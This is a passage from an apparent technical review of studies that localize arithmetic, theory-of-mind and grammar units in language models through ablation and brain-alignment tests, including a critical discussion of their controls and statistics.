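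A fairer test uses all ten models. On MATH, disabling the arithmetic units lowered scores by an average of 1.4 points more than disabling random units, and a paired t-test on the ten differences gives a p-value of about 0.2. On the false-belief questions, the average difference was 2.9 points, with a p-value of about 0.5, so neither difference is significant. Some models may still have specialised units, but to show this, researchers would need to repeat the experiment on those models with new questions and more sets of random units.

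### More models and a second control

Jamaa and colleagues, who included two members of the first team, applied the same two localizers to 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The models had between 3 billion and 90 billion parameters, while AlKhamissi and colleagues had tested none above 13 billion.

The language models also answered the MATH problems, the false-belief questions from ToMi, 686 questions from OpenToM, and 642 from FanToM. OpenToM has longer stories and characters with personalities and intentions. In FanToM, people join and leave a conversation and so miss parts of it. The vision-language models answered 540 questions from MathVista, which has math problems about images, and 1,500 from MMStar. Many MMStar questions are about perception or general science, so it is a weak test of arithmetic units.

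For each model, the team ablated the top 1% of units and, as controls, 15 random sets of the same size and the 1% with the lowest t-values. Ablating the top units did not do significantly more damage than both controls on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, ablating the lowest-ranked units did significantly more damage than ablating either the top units or random ones. The paper charts these results but has no table of scores, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

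The lowest-ranked units are those that respond more strongly to easy sums than to hard ones, not those that don't respond to arithmetic. The team had expected them to matter least and took the MATH result as evidence against the localizer. But a unit that handles small numbers could rank near the bottom and still be useful for many MATH problems, since long algebra problems often involve small numbers. The result therefore shows that a stronger response to hard sums is a poor guide to which units matter for mathematics. It does not show that units unaffected by the contrast matter more than those affected by it.

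The comparison with random units is stronger evidence against the method. A random set has no particular connection to arithmetic or beliefs, so a localizer that finds specialised units should easily outperform it.

### Arithmetic units and questions about beliefs

Jamaa and colleagues then ablated the arithmetic units and tested the language models on the three theory of mind benchmarks. On each benchmark, the models' scores fell more when they lacked their arithmetic units than when they lacked their theory of mind units.

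This may mean that the localizers select the wrong units. The arithmetic localizer could also have found a counterpart of the brain's multiple demand network, in which case ablating it should harm performance on difficult questions about beliefs as well as mathematics. That second explanation fits poorly with the other results, because such a network should also matter more for MATH than random units do, and these units did not.

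Ablating the arithmetic units may also do more general damage because they are more clustered than the theory of mind units. Neither team reports a control for this, such as ablating as many random units in each block as the localizer selected there.

### Four new localizers

Tsvilodub and colleagues asked whether the units a model uses for theory of mind also support pragmatics, the part of language understanding that goes beyond literal meaning. To recognise sarcasm, for example, a listener must work out that the speaker does not believe what they are saying. Brain areas for theory of mind also help people understand non-literal language.

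The team first compared the test scores of 48 models. Models that did better on theory of mind tended to do better on pragmatics, with a correlation of 0.68. Theory of mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than two tests of general language ability did. Both abilities could depend on the same units, but better-trained models could also just be better at both, so the team turned to localizers.

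Four sets of stimuli, called suites, are based on earlier brain-imaging studies. Together they contain 1,400 generated texts, 100 for each of 14 conditions.

| Suite | Target texts | Control texts |
|---|---|---|
| LatentBeliefs | a person has a false belief, or a wish that events do not match | an outdated photograph or document, a description of a person, a description of something non-human, or an event with a mechanical cause |
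| CommunicativeIntent | a deceptive or ironic remark | a literal remark, or one unrelated to the conversation |
| GameBeliefs | what a player in a money game believes | how much money the player ends up with |
| MoralIntent | someone knowingly puts another person in danger | someone accidentally harms themselves |

The team ran localizers on 20 models from the Llama, Qwen, Falcon and Gemma families, with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 19 to 24 theory of mind and pragmatics datasets. They also used two tests of general language ability, BLiMP and SNLI. In SNLI, the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

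### Simple and conjunctive scores

Tsvilodub and colleagues scored units in two ways. The simple score is the t-statistic for all the targets merged against all the controls merged. The conjunctive score, or minimum statistic, is the lowest t-statistic among all pairings of a target condition with a control condition. CommunicativeIntent has two target conditions and two control conditions, so a unit's conjunctive score is the lowest of four values.

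The table shows the average responses of three invented units to these conditions. Each condition has 100 texts, and each unit's responses have a standard deviation of 1 within a condition. The standard error of the difference between two conditions' averages is therefore √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.14, and a difference of 1 gives a t-statistic of about 7.1.

| Unit | Deceptive | Ironic | Literal | Unrelated | Simple score | Conjunctive score |
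|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 8.2 | 0 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.4 | −7.1 |

Unit A responds more to deceptive and ironic remarks than to either control, which is the pattern the localizer is meant to find. Unit B only distinguishes remarks that fit the conversation from ones that don't. The simple score is still higher for B than for A, because the unrelated remarks lower the average of the merged controls. B's conjunctive score is zero, which corrects the ranking.

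Unit C responds most strongly to literal remarks, so its lowest t is −7.1. A strict conjunctive test would reject it because one comparison has the wrong sign. But the paper's formulas rank units by the absolute value of their score, which puts C first with 7.1. Unless the code also checks the sign, the conjunctive method can select units it was meant to exclude.

The same rule affects the control set, the units whose scores are closest to zero. If a unit has no preferences, its four t values differ from zero only by chance, and the lowest will average about −0.8. Unit B's score is closer to zero, so B is more likely to become a control, even though it responds strongly to part of the contrast.

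The team used eight localizers. Five used simple scores, one for each suite and one for all the suites merged. The other three used conjunctive scores, one for LatentBeliefs, one for CommunicativeIntent, and one for the two combined.

### Do the selected units respond to new stories?

The team tested the selected units on texts it had not used to select them. Units from GameBeliefs, MoralIntent and the merged suites passed most often, in at least nine of ten rounds. The other localizers passed less often, the conjunctive ones in as few as five rounds. A coding error kept the combined conjunctive localizer out of this test.

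If the selections were noise, a test at p = 0.05 would pass about once in 20 rounds, so all of these rates are well above chance. Tsvilodub and colleagues' units therefore have reliable preferences, which is harder to establish for units selected with ten stories per condition. But a unit can have a reliable preference without being important for theory of mind, as the results for MoralIntent illustrate.

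### Six predictions

The team made six predictions about ablation before analysing the results. They tested these predictions with a statistical model that combines the results from all the language models and localizers and gives each effect a 95% credible interval. If the statistical model is right, this range has a 95% probability of containing the true value. A positive estimate means a loss, or a larger loss than in the comparison.

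| Prediction | Estimate | 95% interval | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating ToM units lowers scores on ToM tasks | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 | yes |
| It lowers them more than ablating control units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 | yes |
| Ablating ToM units lowers scores on pragmatics tasks | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 | yes |
| It lowers them more than ablating control units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 | yes |
| Ablating ToM units does not lower scores on general language tests | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 | yes, according to the team |
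| It lowers pragmatics scores more than general language scores | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 | no |

The estimates are differences in log-odds if the team used the standard form of this statistical model. Either way, they are not percentage points. The log-odds of a score p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). For a model that begins at 70%, a loss of 0.25 in log-odds lowers the score to about 64.5%, and a loss of 0.06 to about 68.7%.

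Most of the damage was not specific to the theory of mind units. Ablating them lowered theory of mind scores by 0.25, only 0.06 more than ablating the control units. So ablating the control units lowered scores by about 0.19, roughly three quarters as much. The proportion is about the same for pragmatics. The specific effect is probably real, since its interval excludes zero, but it would lower the score of a model that starts at 70% by little more than one percentage point.

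The evidence for the fifth prediction is weak. The team counted it as supported because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes 0.25, the size of the loss on theory of mind tasks. With only two language tests, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss that large. The sixth prediction failed, which also leaves open whether the units matter more for pragmatics than for language in general.

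### The localizers behind the result

The eight localizers gave very different results. The middle columns of the table below show how much more damage ablating the selected units did than ablating the control units.

| Localizer | Loss on ToM tasks | Extra loss on ToM tasks | Extra loss on pragmatics | Loss on language tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameBeliefs | 0.59 | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.61) | 0.50 (0.39 to 0.63) | 0.36 |
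| LatentBeliefs, simple | 0.34 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.40) | 0.22 (0.09 to 0.34) | 0.20 |
| LatentBeliefs, conjunctive | 0.26 | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.27) | 0.15 (0.02 to 0.28) | 0.18 |
| Both combined, conjunctive | 0.14 | −0.04 (−0.17 to 0.09) | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.03) | 0.04 |
| All suites merged | 0.22 | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) | 0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17) | 0.10 |
| CommunicativeIntent, simple | 0.14 | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) | −0.05 (−0.18 to 0.07) | 0.03 |
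| MoralIntent | 0.19 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.02) | −0.08 (−0.20 to 0.05) | 0.08 |
| CommunicativeIntent, conjunctive | 0.08 | −0.12 (−0.24 to 0.02) | −0.13 (−0.26 to −0.01) | 0.03 |

Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge that the GameBeliefs and LatentBeliefs localizers account for most of the overall effect. GameBeliefs contributes the most, and without it the extra loss averages about 0.01 across the other seven localizers on both kinds of task, because the negative estimates cancel the positive ones from LatentBeliefs.

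GameBeliefs is also the only localizer whose units clearly harmed general language ability, with an interval of 0.06 to 0.64, so some of its large effect on theory of mind may be general damage. LatentBeliefs gives cleaner evidence because the units from its simple version did clearly more harm than its control units on both kinds of task, with no clear loss on the language tests.

For the remaining five localizers, ablating the control units lowered theory of mind scores at least as much as ablating the selected units, similar to Jamaa and colleagues' results. These five include MoralIntent, even though its units had some of the most reliable preferences. For the conjunctive version of CommunicativeIntent, ablating the control units hurt pragmatics performance clearly more than ablating the selected units. This might be because the control set included units that respond to part of the contrast,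 such as B in the example.

The team found it puzzling that CommunicativeIntent failed, since recognising deception and irony is close to the ability under study. The localizer may have selected units that help choose the answer word instead of units that help infer what the speaker meant. The model has to label each remark, and the correct label is always "deceitful" or "ironic" for a target and "literal" or "meaningless" for a control. The team measured activations at the last token before the answer, where the model is preparing to produce one of these words. The selected units are concentrated in the last layers, where a model determines its next token, which fits this explanation.

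In the published MoralIntent example, the answer options also differ between conditions. The options for describing an action are "permissible" or "forbidden" in the target, and "a good idea" or "a bad idea" in the control. Researchers could test the explanation by giving both conditions the same answer options and rerunning the localizer.

### Theory of mind or keeping track of objects

Answering a question about a false belief requires a model to track where an object was and where it is now. The selected units might therefore track facts in a story and have no special role in reasoning about minds. Tsvilodub and colleagues examined this in 13 models with an entity tracking task, in which the model is given the contents of several boxes and has to state what one of them contains. They also tested the models on analogies.

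For most suites, including LatentBeliefs and GameBeliefs, ablating the selected units harmed entity tracking at least as much as theory of mind or pragmatics. The effect on analogies was smaller or less consistent. The units therefore matter more for some kinds of reasoning than others, but they are not specific to reasoning about minds, because the box task used to test entity tracking involves no beliefs.

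The team suggests that theory of mind and pragmatics may both depend on a shared mechanism for tracking entities, in addition to mechanisms for social reasoning. The ablations support the shared tracking mechanism better than the social reasoning mechanisms. To find units specific to social reasoning, researchers would need a control condition that requires as much tracking as the target. The GameBeliefs controls partly do this because they use the same stories, but the final question asks for something different.

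### Why the conclusions differ

The three studies differ in most of the choices that could affect the result:

| Study | Texts per condition | Pooling | How they scored answers | Control units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | 10 for beliefs, 100 for arithmetic | average over tokens | probability of each option | random |
| Jamaa and colleagues | 10 for beliefs, 100 for arithmetic | average over tokens | letter the model wrote | random, and lowest t |
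| Tsvilodub and colleagues | 100 | last token before the answer | average log-probability per token of each option | t closest to zero |

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counted as a positive result. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for individual models with the expected pattern, while Jamaa and colleagues looked for an average difference on each benchmark. The two sets of results are compatible, since the scores from AlKhamissi and colleagues also show no significant average difference. The studies also shared only four language models, including just one of the three with the arithmetic pattern and one of the four with the theory of mind pattern.

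Tsvilodub and colleagues could detect a much smaller average effect than Jamaa and colleagues because they combined 20 models, eight localizers and about 20 datasets per model. In AlKhamissi and colleagues' results, the difference between ablating selected and random units had a standard deviation across models of 3.2 points on MATH and 12.6 on false-belief questions. If the difference varied as much in Jamaa and colleagues' 11 models, they would have needed an average difference of about 2.1 points on MATH, or 8.4 on false-belief questions, to reach significance. They would usually have missed an effect of one or two points.

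Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute their more positive result to their larger set of stimuli. Ten stories per condition give unreliable selections, but the evidence for this explanation is mixed. The arithmetic localizer had 100 problems per condition and still failed in most models. Among the theory of mind localizers, the one that merged all 1,400 texts did no more damage to theory of mind than its control units, while GameBeliefs, with 200 texts, had the largest effect. The content of the stimuli therefore seems to matter at least as much as their number. None of the three teams has tested this directly by selecting units with 10, 30 and 100 LatentBeliefs stories per condition and comparing the damage.

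The choice of control units could explain more of the disagreement than the table suggests. Tsvilodub and colleagues ranked units by absolute t, so their theory of mind units could include some that Jamaa and colleagues would have put in their lowest-ranked control set. Jamaa and colleagues found that such units matter for MATH, which is some reason to prefer ranking by absolute value, at least for arithmetic. But Tsvilodub and colleagues did not compare their selected units with random ones. Units with a t near zero may be less important to a model than average, which would make them an easier control to beat.

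None of the three studies isolates the effect of pooling. It could be large for GameBeliefs, where the two conditions share a story and differ only in the question and answer options. An average over all the tokens would consist mostly of identical activations, whereas the last token reflects the question directly. The studies also don't test scoring as an explanation. If a model fails to write a valid letter, that would add to the measured loss for both selected and random units, and could hide a small difference between them.

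Model size is a less likely explanation. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no clear difference in the effect of ablation between small, medium and large models, and Jamaa and colleagues obtained their negative result with models across a similar range of sizes. A model's initial score may matter more. Three of AlKhamissi and colleagues' ten models averaged between 48 and 52 on ToMi before ablation, so ablation could hardly lower their scores, whereas Tsvilodub and colleagues left out any dataset on which a model started at chance.

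Tsvilodub and colleagues did not test an arithmetic localizer, so their more positive result applies only to theory of mind. For arithmetic, there are still only two studies: one found an effect in three of ten models, and the other found none on average. The obvious next step is to apply the third team's methods to arithmetic, using problems with numbers of equal length, measurements at the last token before the answer, and both random and unresponsive units as controls.

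## Grammatical localizers: correct against incorrect sentences

The language, arithmetic and theory of mind localizers all compare texts that differ in several ways. Kryvosheieva and colleagues instead compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones that usually differ by one word. They selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the grammatical sentences. They did this separately for 67 points of English grammar, so they could also test whether a model uses the same units for different rules.

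They tested seven models with between 1.5 and 7.2 billion parameters: GPT2-XL, Llama-3.2-3B, Falcon3-3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma-3-4B, DeepSeek-7B and Mistral-7B.

### The sentence pairs

The sentences come from BLiMP, one of the benchmarks that AlKhamissi and colleagues used to test their ablated models. To build it, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) wrote a template for each of 67 grammatical phenomena, which they grouped into 12 categories such as subject-verb agreement. A program filled each template 1,000 times from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, producing pairs of one correct and one incorrect sentence. As a check, 20 people judged five pairs from each phenomenon, and the majority chose the sentence intended as correct in 96.4% of cases.

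One pair is the correct "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and the incorrect "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured activations at the last token, which is the same in both sentences, so any difference there must come from the verb. The two verbs differ both in their ending and in whether they match the subject. If half the pairs have singular subjects, the "-s" will be correct as often as it is wrong, and a unit that responds only to the ending will show no difference on average between correct and incorrect sentences. The remaining differences are the mismatch itself and its consequences, such as the lower probability of the incorrect sentence.

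Other phenomena are harder to balance. In "Brett knew what many waiters find", "what" stands for the missing object of "find", a relation linguists call a filler-gap dependency. The incorrect version replaces "what" with "that". If every pair uses this contrast, a unit that responds to question words will separate the correct sentences from the incorrect ones, even if its response doesn't depend on whether "find" has an object.

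### Selecting units from two halves of the data

To test whether the localizer selects the same units each time, Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran it separately on two halves of each phenomenon's sentence pairs. They measured overlap as the fraction of units in one selection that were also in the other. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 86,016 units, each selection contains 860. Two random selections of that size would share about nine units, or 1%.

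Averaged over the seven models, the overlap ranged from 63% to 95% depending on the phenomenon. The team also split the pairs into five groups of 200 and counted the units selected with every group. This stricter measure gave somewhat lower overlap, but the selections remained consistent.

For comparison, the team ran the localizer on grammatical sentences alone, after randomly labelling half of them "ungrammatical". The overlap fell to 1.03%, which suggests that the localizer selects the same units consistently only when the conditions really differ, and not merely because those units have large or variable values. This only partly answers the outlier objection to the language localizer, because a real difference between the conditions could still make the localizer select an outlier dimension.

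The shuffled-label control cannot show that the units ignore quirks of BLiMP's templates, although the team also took the result as evidence of this. A quirk found in every sentence has no effect on the ranking, whether or not the labels are shuffled. A quirk found only in the correct sentences, such as the word "what", would affect the real localizer, but after shuffling it appears equally often under both labels. The control would therefore give about 1% whether the original units responded to grammar or to "what".

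Templates are a particular concern because both halves of the data come from the same template, so high overlap between them could come from a feature of that one sentence pattern. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP because its sentences often have little structural variety and implausible meanings.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues addressed this more directly by running the localizer on three other collections of sentence pairs. Linzen and colleagues built one of these by taking sentences from Wikipedia and changing the number of the verb. The units selected with these collections overlapped with the BLiMP units significantly more than expected by chance (p = 0.03). The comparison covered only subject-verb agreement and filler-gap dependencies, and two of the three collections contained only agreement. The overlap is good evidence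 that the agreement units are not specific to BLiMP's templates, but little evidence about most of the other phenomena.

### Ablation on new sentence pairs

To find out whether the models need these units, the team selected them with 500 pairs and tested the ablated model on the other 500. A model got a pair right if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over all phenomena and models. For zero ablation, the figures for random units are also averaged over four sets of units.

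| Ablation | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% of units, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% of units, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1% of units, set to an average | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

At 0.5% or 1% of units, ablating the selected units did about five times as much harm as ablating random ones. At 5%, ablating random units did nearly as much harm as ablating the selected ones, so most of the harm at that size is general damage to the model.

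The averages combine very different results from the seven models. Ablating the top 1% lowered accuracy by 20.91 points in Gemma, 12.72 in Mistral, and between 3.9 and 5.6 in GPT2-XL, Llama, Falcon and Phi. DeepSeek lost only 0.76 points, less than the seven models lost on average from random ablation. Its results were also inconsistent across phenomena. Gemma and Mistral account for nearly two thirds of the total loss, and the other five models lost an average of 3.9 points.

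These losses are much smaller than those AlKhamissi and colleagues found with the language localizer, where ablating 1% of units lowered their models' BLiMP scores by 24 points on average. The two studies used mostly different models, but the gap suggests that the units that best separate sentences from non-words matter more for grammar than those that best separate correct from incorrect sentences. This may be because the language localizer finds units that a model needs to process any text. A model may also represent each grammatical distinction in several places, so it can still make the distinction without its most selective units.

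Across the 67 phenomena, the team found no significant relationship between how much the selections from the two halves overlapped and how far accuracy dropped. This is partly because the overlap was at least 63% for every phenomenon, and a relationship is harder to detect over such a narrow range. The result also means that high overlap cannot replace an ablation test, since a unit may distinguish correct from incorrect sentences every time and still have little influence on the model's output.

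### The check with averages

To check that the damage did not come only from setting units to zero, the team repeated the experiment but set the units to an average instead. Changing the selected units again did more harm than changing random ones, but the difference shrank from 5.93 points to 2.06.

It is unclear what the team averaged. The stated aim was to give each unit the value it typically takes for grammatical sentences, which would require a separate average for every unit. But the appendix describes the average as taken over "the activations of all units in all layers", which would be a single number for the whole model. Two results fit the second description better:

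- In five of the seven models, the averages were close to zero, and the losses from the two kinds of ablation were almost perfectly correlated across phenomena (0.988 or higher). A single average over positive and negative values would naturally come out near zero. Separate averages would include some large values if the model has outlier dimensions.
- Random ablation became more harmful, with the average loss rising from 1.68 to 5.82 points. If the five models with near-zero averages barely changed, the increase must have come from GPT2-XL and Gemma, at about 14 points each. Giving each unit its own average normally does less harm than setting it to zero.

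If the team did use one number, an outlier dimension whose value normally stays near 50 would have dropped to about zero in both experiments, so the check would not rule out damage from abnormal values. Even if the team used separate averages, the replacement in the five models was so close to zero that the second experiment nearly repeated the first.

### Which phenomena share units

Kryvosheieva and colleagues then compared the units selected for each of the 67 phenomena, using all 1,000 sentence pairs per phenomenon. Among the 2,211 combinations of two phenomena, the highest overlap, 86%, was between two tests of agreement between a determiner (a word such as "this" or "those") and its noun. The first test changes the noun ("that chair" and "that chairs"), and the second changes the determiner ("that chair" and "those chair"). As long as the sentences mix singular and plural, no single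 word or ending separates correct from incorrect in both tests, so the units selected in both probably respond to the mismatch between determiner and noun.

At the other extreme, one kind of subject-verb agreement shared only 0.05% of its units with a restriction on forming questions, well below the 1% expected by chance. Overlap can fall below chance when the two sets of units lie in different parts of the model. When the team searched the outputs of the attention and MLP parts separately, the units for subject-verb agreement were mostly in the final blocks, while those for island effects, the category that includes the question restriction, were mostly in the first blocks.

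No unit appeared in all 67 selections of any model. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma, appeared in 52.

The team expected more overlap between phenomena in the same BLiMP category than between phenomena in different categories, and reports a significant difference (t = 2.07, p = 0.0312). The test was probably one-sided, because the two-sided p-value for t = 2.07 is higher than 0.0312 at any sample size. A two-sided test would give about 0.06.

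Most of the difference comes from three categories. Phenomena within determiner-noun agreement shared 69% of their units on average, and those within subject-verb agreement shared 40%. Those within anaphor agreement, which requires "themselves" rather than "herself" after "many girls", shared 23%. Phenomena from different agreement categories also shared 15% to 23% of their units on average, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement phenomena and other phenomena.

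In several other textbook categories, the phenomena shared few units. The units selected for two phenomena about quantifiers, such as "fewer than" and "at most", were mostly different, as were those for the two phenomena about irregular verb forms. The team concluded that these categories have no counterpart in the models, and that the models have no general-purpose units for grammar. The results were similar when the team selected 0.5% or 5% of units instead.

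Which units a localizer selects depends on what each phenomenon contrasts. A unit that responds to past participles such as "broken" will respond more to the correct version in the pair "the broken vase" and "the broke vase", but more to the incorrect version in the pair "Aaron broke the unicycle" and "Aaron broken the unicycle". A localizer that keeps only the units with the highest t-values would select this unit for the first contrast and reject it for the second, although the unit responds to the participle in both. Agreement is less prone to this problem because the correct form changes from sentence to sentence.

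In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka used a causal method, swapping activations between inputs, to look for shared mechanisms beyond grammatical agreement. They found a localized mechanism that serves several filler-gap constructions. Low overlap between the units selected for two constructions therefore doesn't show that a model handles them separately.

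High overlap can also exaggerate how much two phenomena share, because the localizer may count the same coordinate in many blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, an overlap of 23% is about 200 units, but these would be only ten distinct coordinates if each difference persisted through 20 blocks.

Researchers can build the comparison between phenomena into the score instead of comparing the selected units afterwards. As Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe it, the syntactic selectivity index of Duan and colleagues measures how strongly a unit distinguishes correct from incorrect sentences for one phenomenon relative to the others. A unit that responds to every kind of error would get a high t-value for each phenomenon but a low index for all of them. Duan and colleagues tracked how units with a high index emerge during training and found that ablating them raises perplexity on grammatical sentences.

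### Russian, Chinese and a comparison of 57 languages

The team repeated the analysis in Russian and Chinese with Gemma, which supports both languages. The Russian benchmark has 45 phenomena and the Chinese one has 38, with 1,000 pairs per phenomenon. Selections from two halves of the data overlapped by 66% in Russian and 82% in Chinese, compared with 83% for the same model in English.

Agreement categories were again among the most coherent. In Russian, agreement of anaphors and agreement within noun phrases were among the top three. In Chinese, where verbs don't change with their subjects, the most coherent category was number agreement of anaphors. But some agreement categories in both languages were not especially coherent, so the pattern is weaker than in English.

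Units for agreement in Russian and English overlapped by 10% on average, and those for Chinese and English by 2.2%, not far above chance. To test whether the similarity of two languages explains such differences, the team used *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a collection of minimal pairs that covers subject-verb number agreement in 90 languages. Overlap in Gemma ranged from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to none for some language pairs, such as Tamil and Breton. Among the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, those with more similar grammar shared more units.

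Grammar may not be the cause of these differences in overlap. Serbo-Croatian and Czech also have many related words and endings, so a tokenizer can give them some of the same tokens. And if Gemma barely knows a language, the localizer will select mostly noise, and the overlap with every other language will be low. Comparing the units selected from two halves of each language's sentences would show how much of the variation this noise explains. Researchers could also compare languages with similar grammar but little shared vocabulary.

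### Replacing a word without breaking a rule

Agreement units might respond to any word that does not fit, even if it breaks no grammatical rule. To test this, Kryvosheieva and colleagues took BLiMP's grammatical sentences and replaced the first noun with another noun, or a verb with another verb. In an invented example, "These casseroles disgust Kayla" would become "These envelopes disgust Kayla". The new word had to be within three characters of the original's length and within a factor of ten of its frequency. The team checked about 1,000 noun pairs and 1,000 verb pairs by hand to make sure the new sentences were still grammatical, then ran the localizer on each set.

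The selected units overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33% on average, less than the 15% to 23% overlap between units for different kinds of agreement. The team concluded that agreement units respond mainly to grammar rather than meaning.

The gap is small at the lower end of that range. Agreement units also overlapped more with the units for replaced words (13%) than with those for other grammatical phenomena (6% to 8%). If agreement units responded only to grammar, the opposite would be more likely.

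Two features of the materials make the result hard to interpret. BLiMP's correct sentences can already be odd (Warstadt and colleagues give the example "Sam ran around some glaciers"), so replacing a word doesn't always make a sentence less sensible. The frequency limit is also loose. A language has many more rare words than common ones, so the replacements may tend to be rarer than the originals, and the localizer may have found units that respond to word frequency.

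### Shared computation or a shared signal of error

Different kinds of agreement could share units for two reasons. The same units might carry number information forward for verbs, determiners and pronouns. For example, to prefer "disgust" to "disgusts", a model has to carry forward the information that "casseroles" is plural and use it at the verb. Alternatively, the model might handle each kind of agreement separately, while the same units respond to the outcome, such as whether the sentence so far is likely.

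The method is better at detecting the outcome of a mismatch because the team measured activations at the end of the sentence, after the model had processed the mismatch. The localizer also selects units with larger values for correct sentences, so a shared error signal would be activity that weakens after a mistake. The overlap with replaced words favours this explanation, since those sentences break no rule but may be less likely than the originals.

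A single error signal cannot account for all the results. Units for such a signal should appear in most of the 67 selections, but phenomena from different categories usually shared few units. An error signal would therefore have to be fairly specific to agreement, perhaps because all agreement errors involve the wrong form of an otherwise suitable word.

Evidence from mBERT, an older multilingual model, supports a shared computation. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) ranked mBERT's neurons by their causal effect on its predictions and kept the top 30 for each sentence structure. Different agreement structures shared some of these neurons, but no agreement structure shared any with the tests of plausible meaning or common word pairs. If the shared neurons simply responded to unlikely text, they should have appeared in those tests too.

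Research with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, suggests that a general signal of grammaticality may exist. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that probe scores separated BLiMP's correct and incorrect sentences better than the model's probabilities did. The two measures were only moderately correlated, so the probes were not just recovering probability. A probe can combine small contributions from thousands of units, none of which would rank in the top 1%. A model could therefore have a general signal spread across many units even if it has no general-purpose grammar units.

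*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trains probes on correct sentences with low probability and incorrect sentences with high probability, then tests the probes on new sentences. A localizer that used such sentences could no longer select units merely because they respond more to likely text.

Researchers could also compare a model's activations after "the cats" and "the cat", when it has to predict a plural or a singular verb but no error has occurred. Units that carry the subject's number should already respond differently to the two phrases, while units that respond to errors should not. Researchers could also ablate the units that subject-verb agreement shares with determiner-noun agreement and see whether accuracy falls on both. Kryvosheieva and colleagues' ablations show that some models need the units selected for a given phenomenon, but they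 acknowledge that they have not established how much the shared units matter.

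## Predicting brain recordings from the selected units

To test whether a model's language units behave like the brain regions that inspired the localizer, researchers measure how well the units' activations predict the brain responses of people who read or hear the same text. They call the result brain alignment, or a brain score. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that small sets of language units predicted brain responses better than randomly chosen units did. But a network with random weights can also predict brain responses, so a good score does not by itself show that a model has learned anything about language.

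### How researchers measure alignment

For each sentence s, researchers have a measured brain response y(s), for example from one voxel, and the values of k units, r₁(s) to rₖ(s). They look for weights that turn the unit values into a prediction:

predicted y(s) = a + b₁r₁(s) + b₂r₂(s) + … + bₖrₖ(s)

The usual method is ridge regression. It chooses the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

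sum of squared prediction errors + λ(b₁² + b₂² + … + bₖ²)

The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. Without the penalty, a regression with more units than sentences could fit its training sentences perfectly and still fail on new ones. This is a risk here because 1% of LLaMA-2-13B's units is 2,048, and one of the brain experiments used only 243 sentences.

The researchers then predict the responses to sentences they left out of the fitting and correlate the predictions with the measured responses. AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated this for ten splits of the data and averaged the correlations.

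Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. Researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the best score the data should allow, often by predicting one participant's responses from those of the others. If the ceiling is 0.56 and a model scores 0.28, it has reached half the possible correlation.

The result can depend heavily on which sentences are held out. fMRI signals drift slowly, so two sentences read one after the other tend to produce similar responses regardless of content. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can score well just by having similar activations for neighbouring sentences. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) showed this on a widely used set of recordings by Pereira and colleagues, using features that encoded only which passage a sentence came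 from and roughly where it stood in that passage. When the sentences were split at random, these features predicted the brain responses better than GPT2-XL did, and they accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other.

Keeping each passage entirely in the training set or the test set removes this shortcut. It also reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers, so the middle layers, which had predicted worst with random splits, now predicted best. Even then, Feghhi and colleagues could explain most of the trained model's score with the length of each sentence, its position in the passage, and a fixed vector for each word. Sentence structure and the meaning of words in context added only a little.

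### Language units against random units

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared language units with random units in the ten models they had ablated, using two fMRI datasets. In the Pereira data, nine people read 384 sentences and six others read 243, all in short passages on 24 topics. AlKhamissi's team kept each passage whole when splitting these data into training and test sets. For the second dataset, Tuckute and colleagues had five people read 1,000 unrelated six-word sentences, then averaged the responses over the language network and the participants to get one number per sentence.

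For each model, the team used between 0.03125% and 1% of the units to predict the brain responses, choosing the most language-selective units once and random units three times. The table gives the p-values from a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "language" and "random" 10,000 times to measure how often chance alone produces a difference this large.

| Share of units | Number of units, depending on the model | p, Pereira data | p, Tuckute data |
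|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03125% | 11 to 64 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 0.0625% | 23 to 128 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| 0.125% | 46 to 256 | 0.138 | below 0.001 |
| 0.25% | 92 to 512 | 0.548 | 0.013 |
| 0.5% | 184 to 1,024 | 0.195 | 0.169 |
| 1% | 368 to 2,048 | 0.084 | 0.458 |

Language units had a significant advantage at the two smallest sizes in the Pereira data and at the four smallest in the Tuckute data. There was no significant difference in either dataset at 0.5% and 1%, the sizes at which ablation did the most damage.

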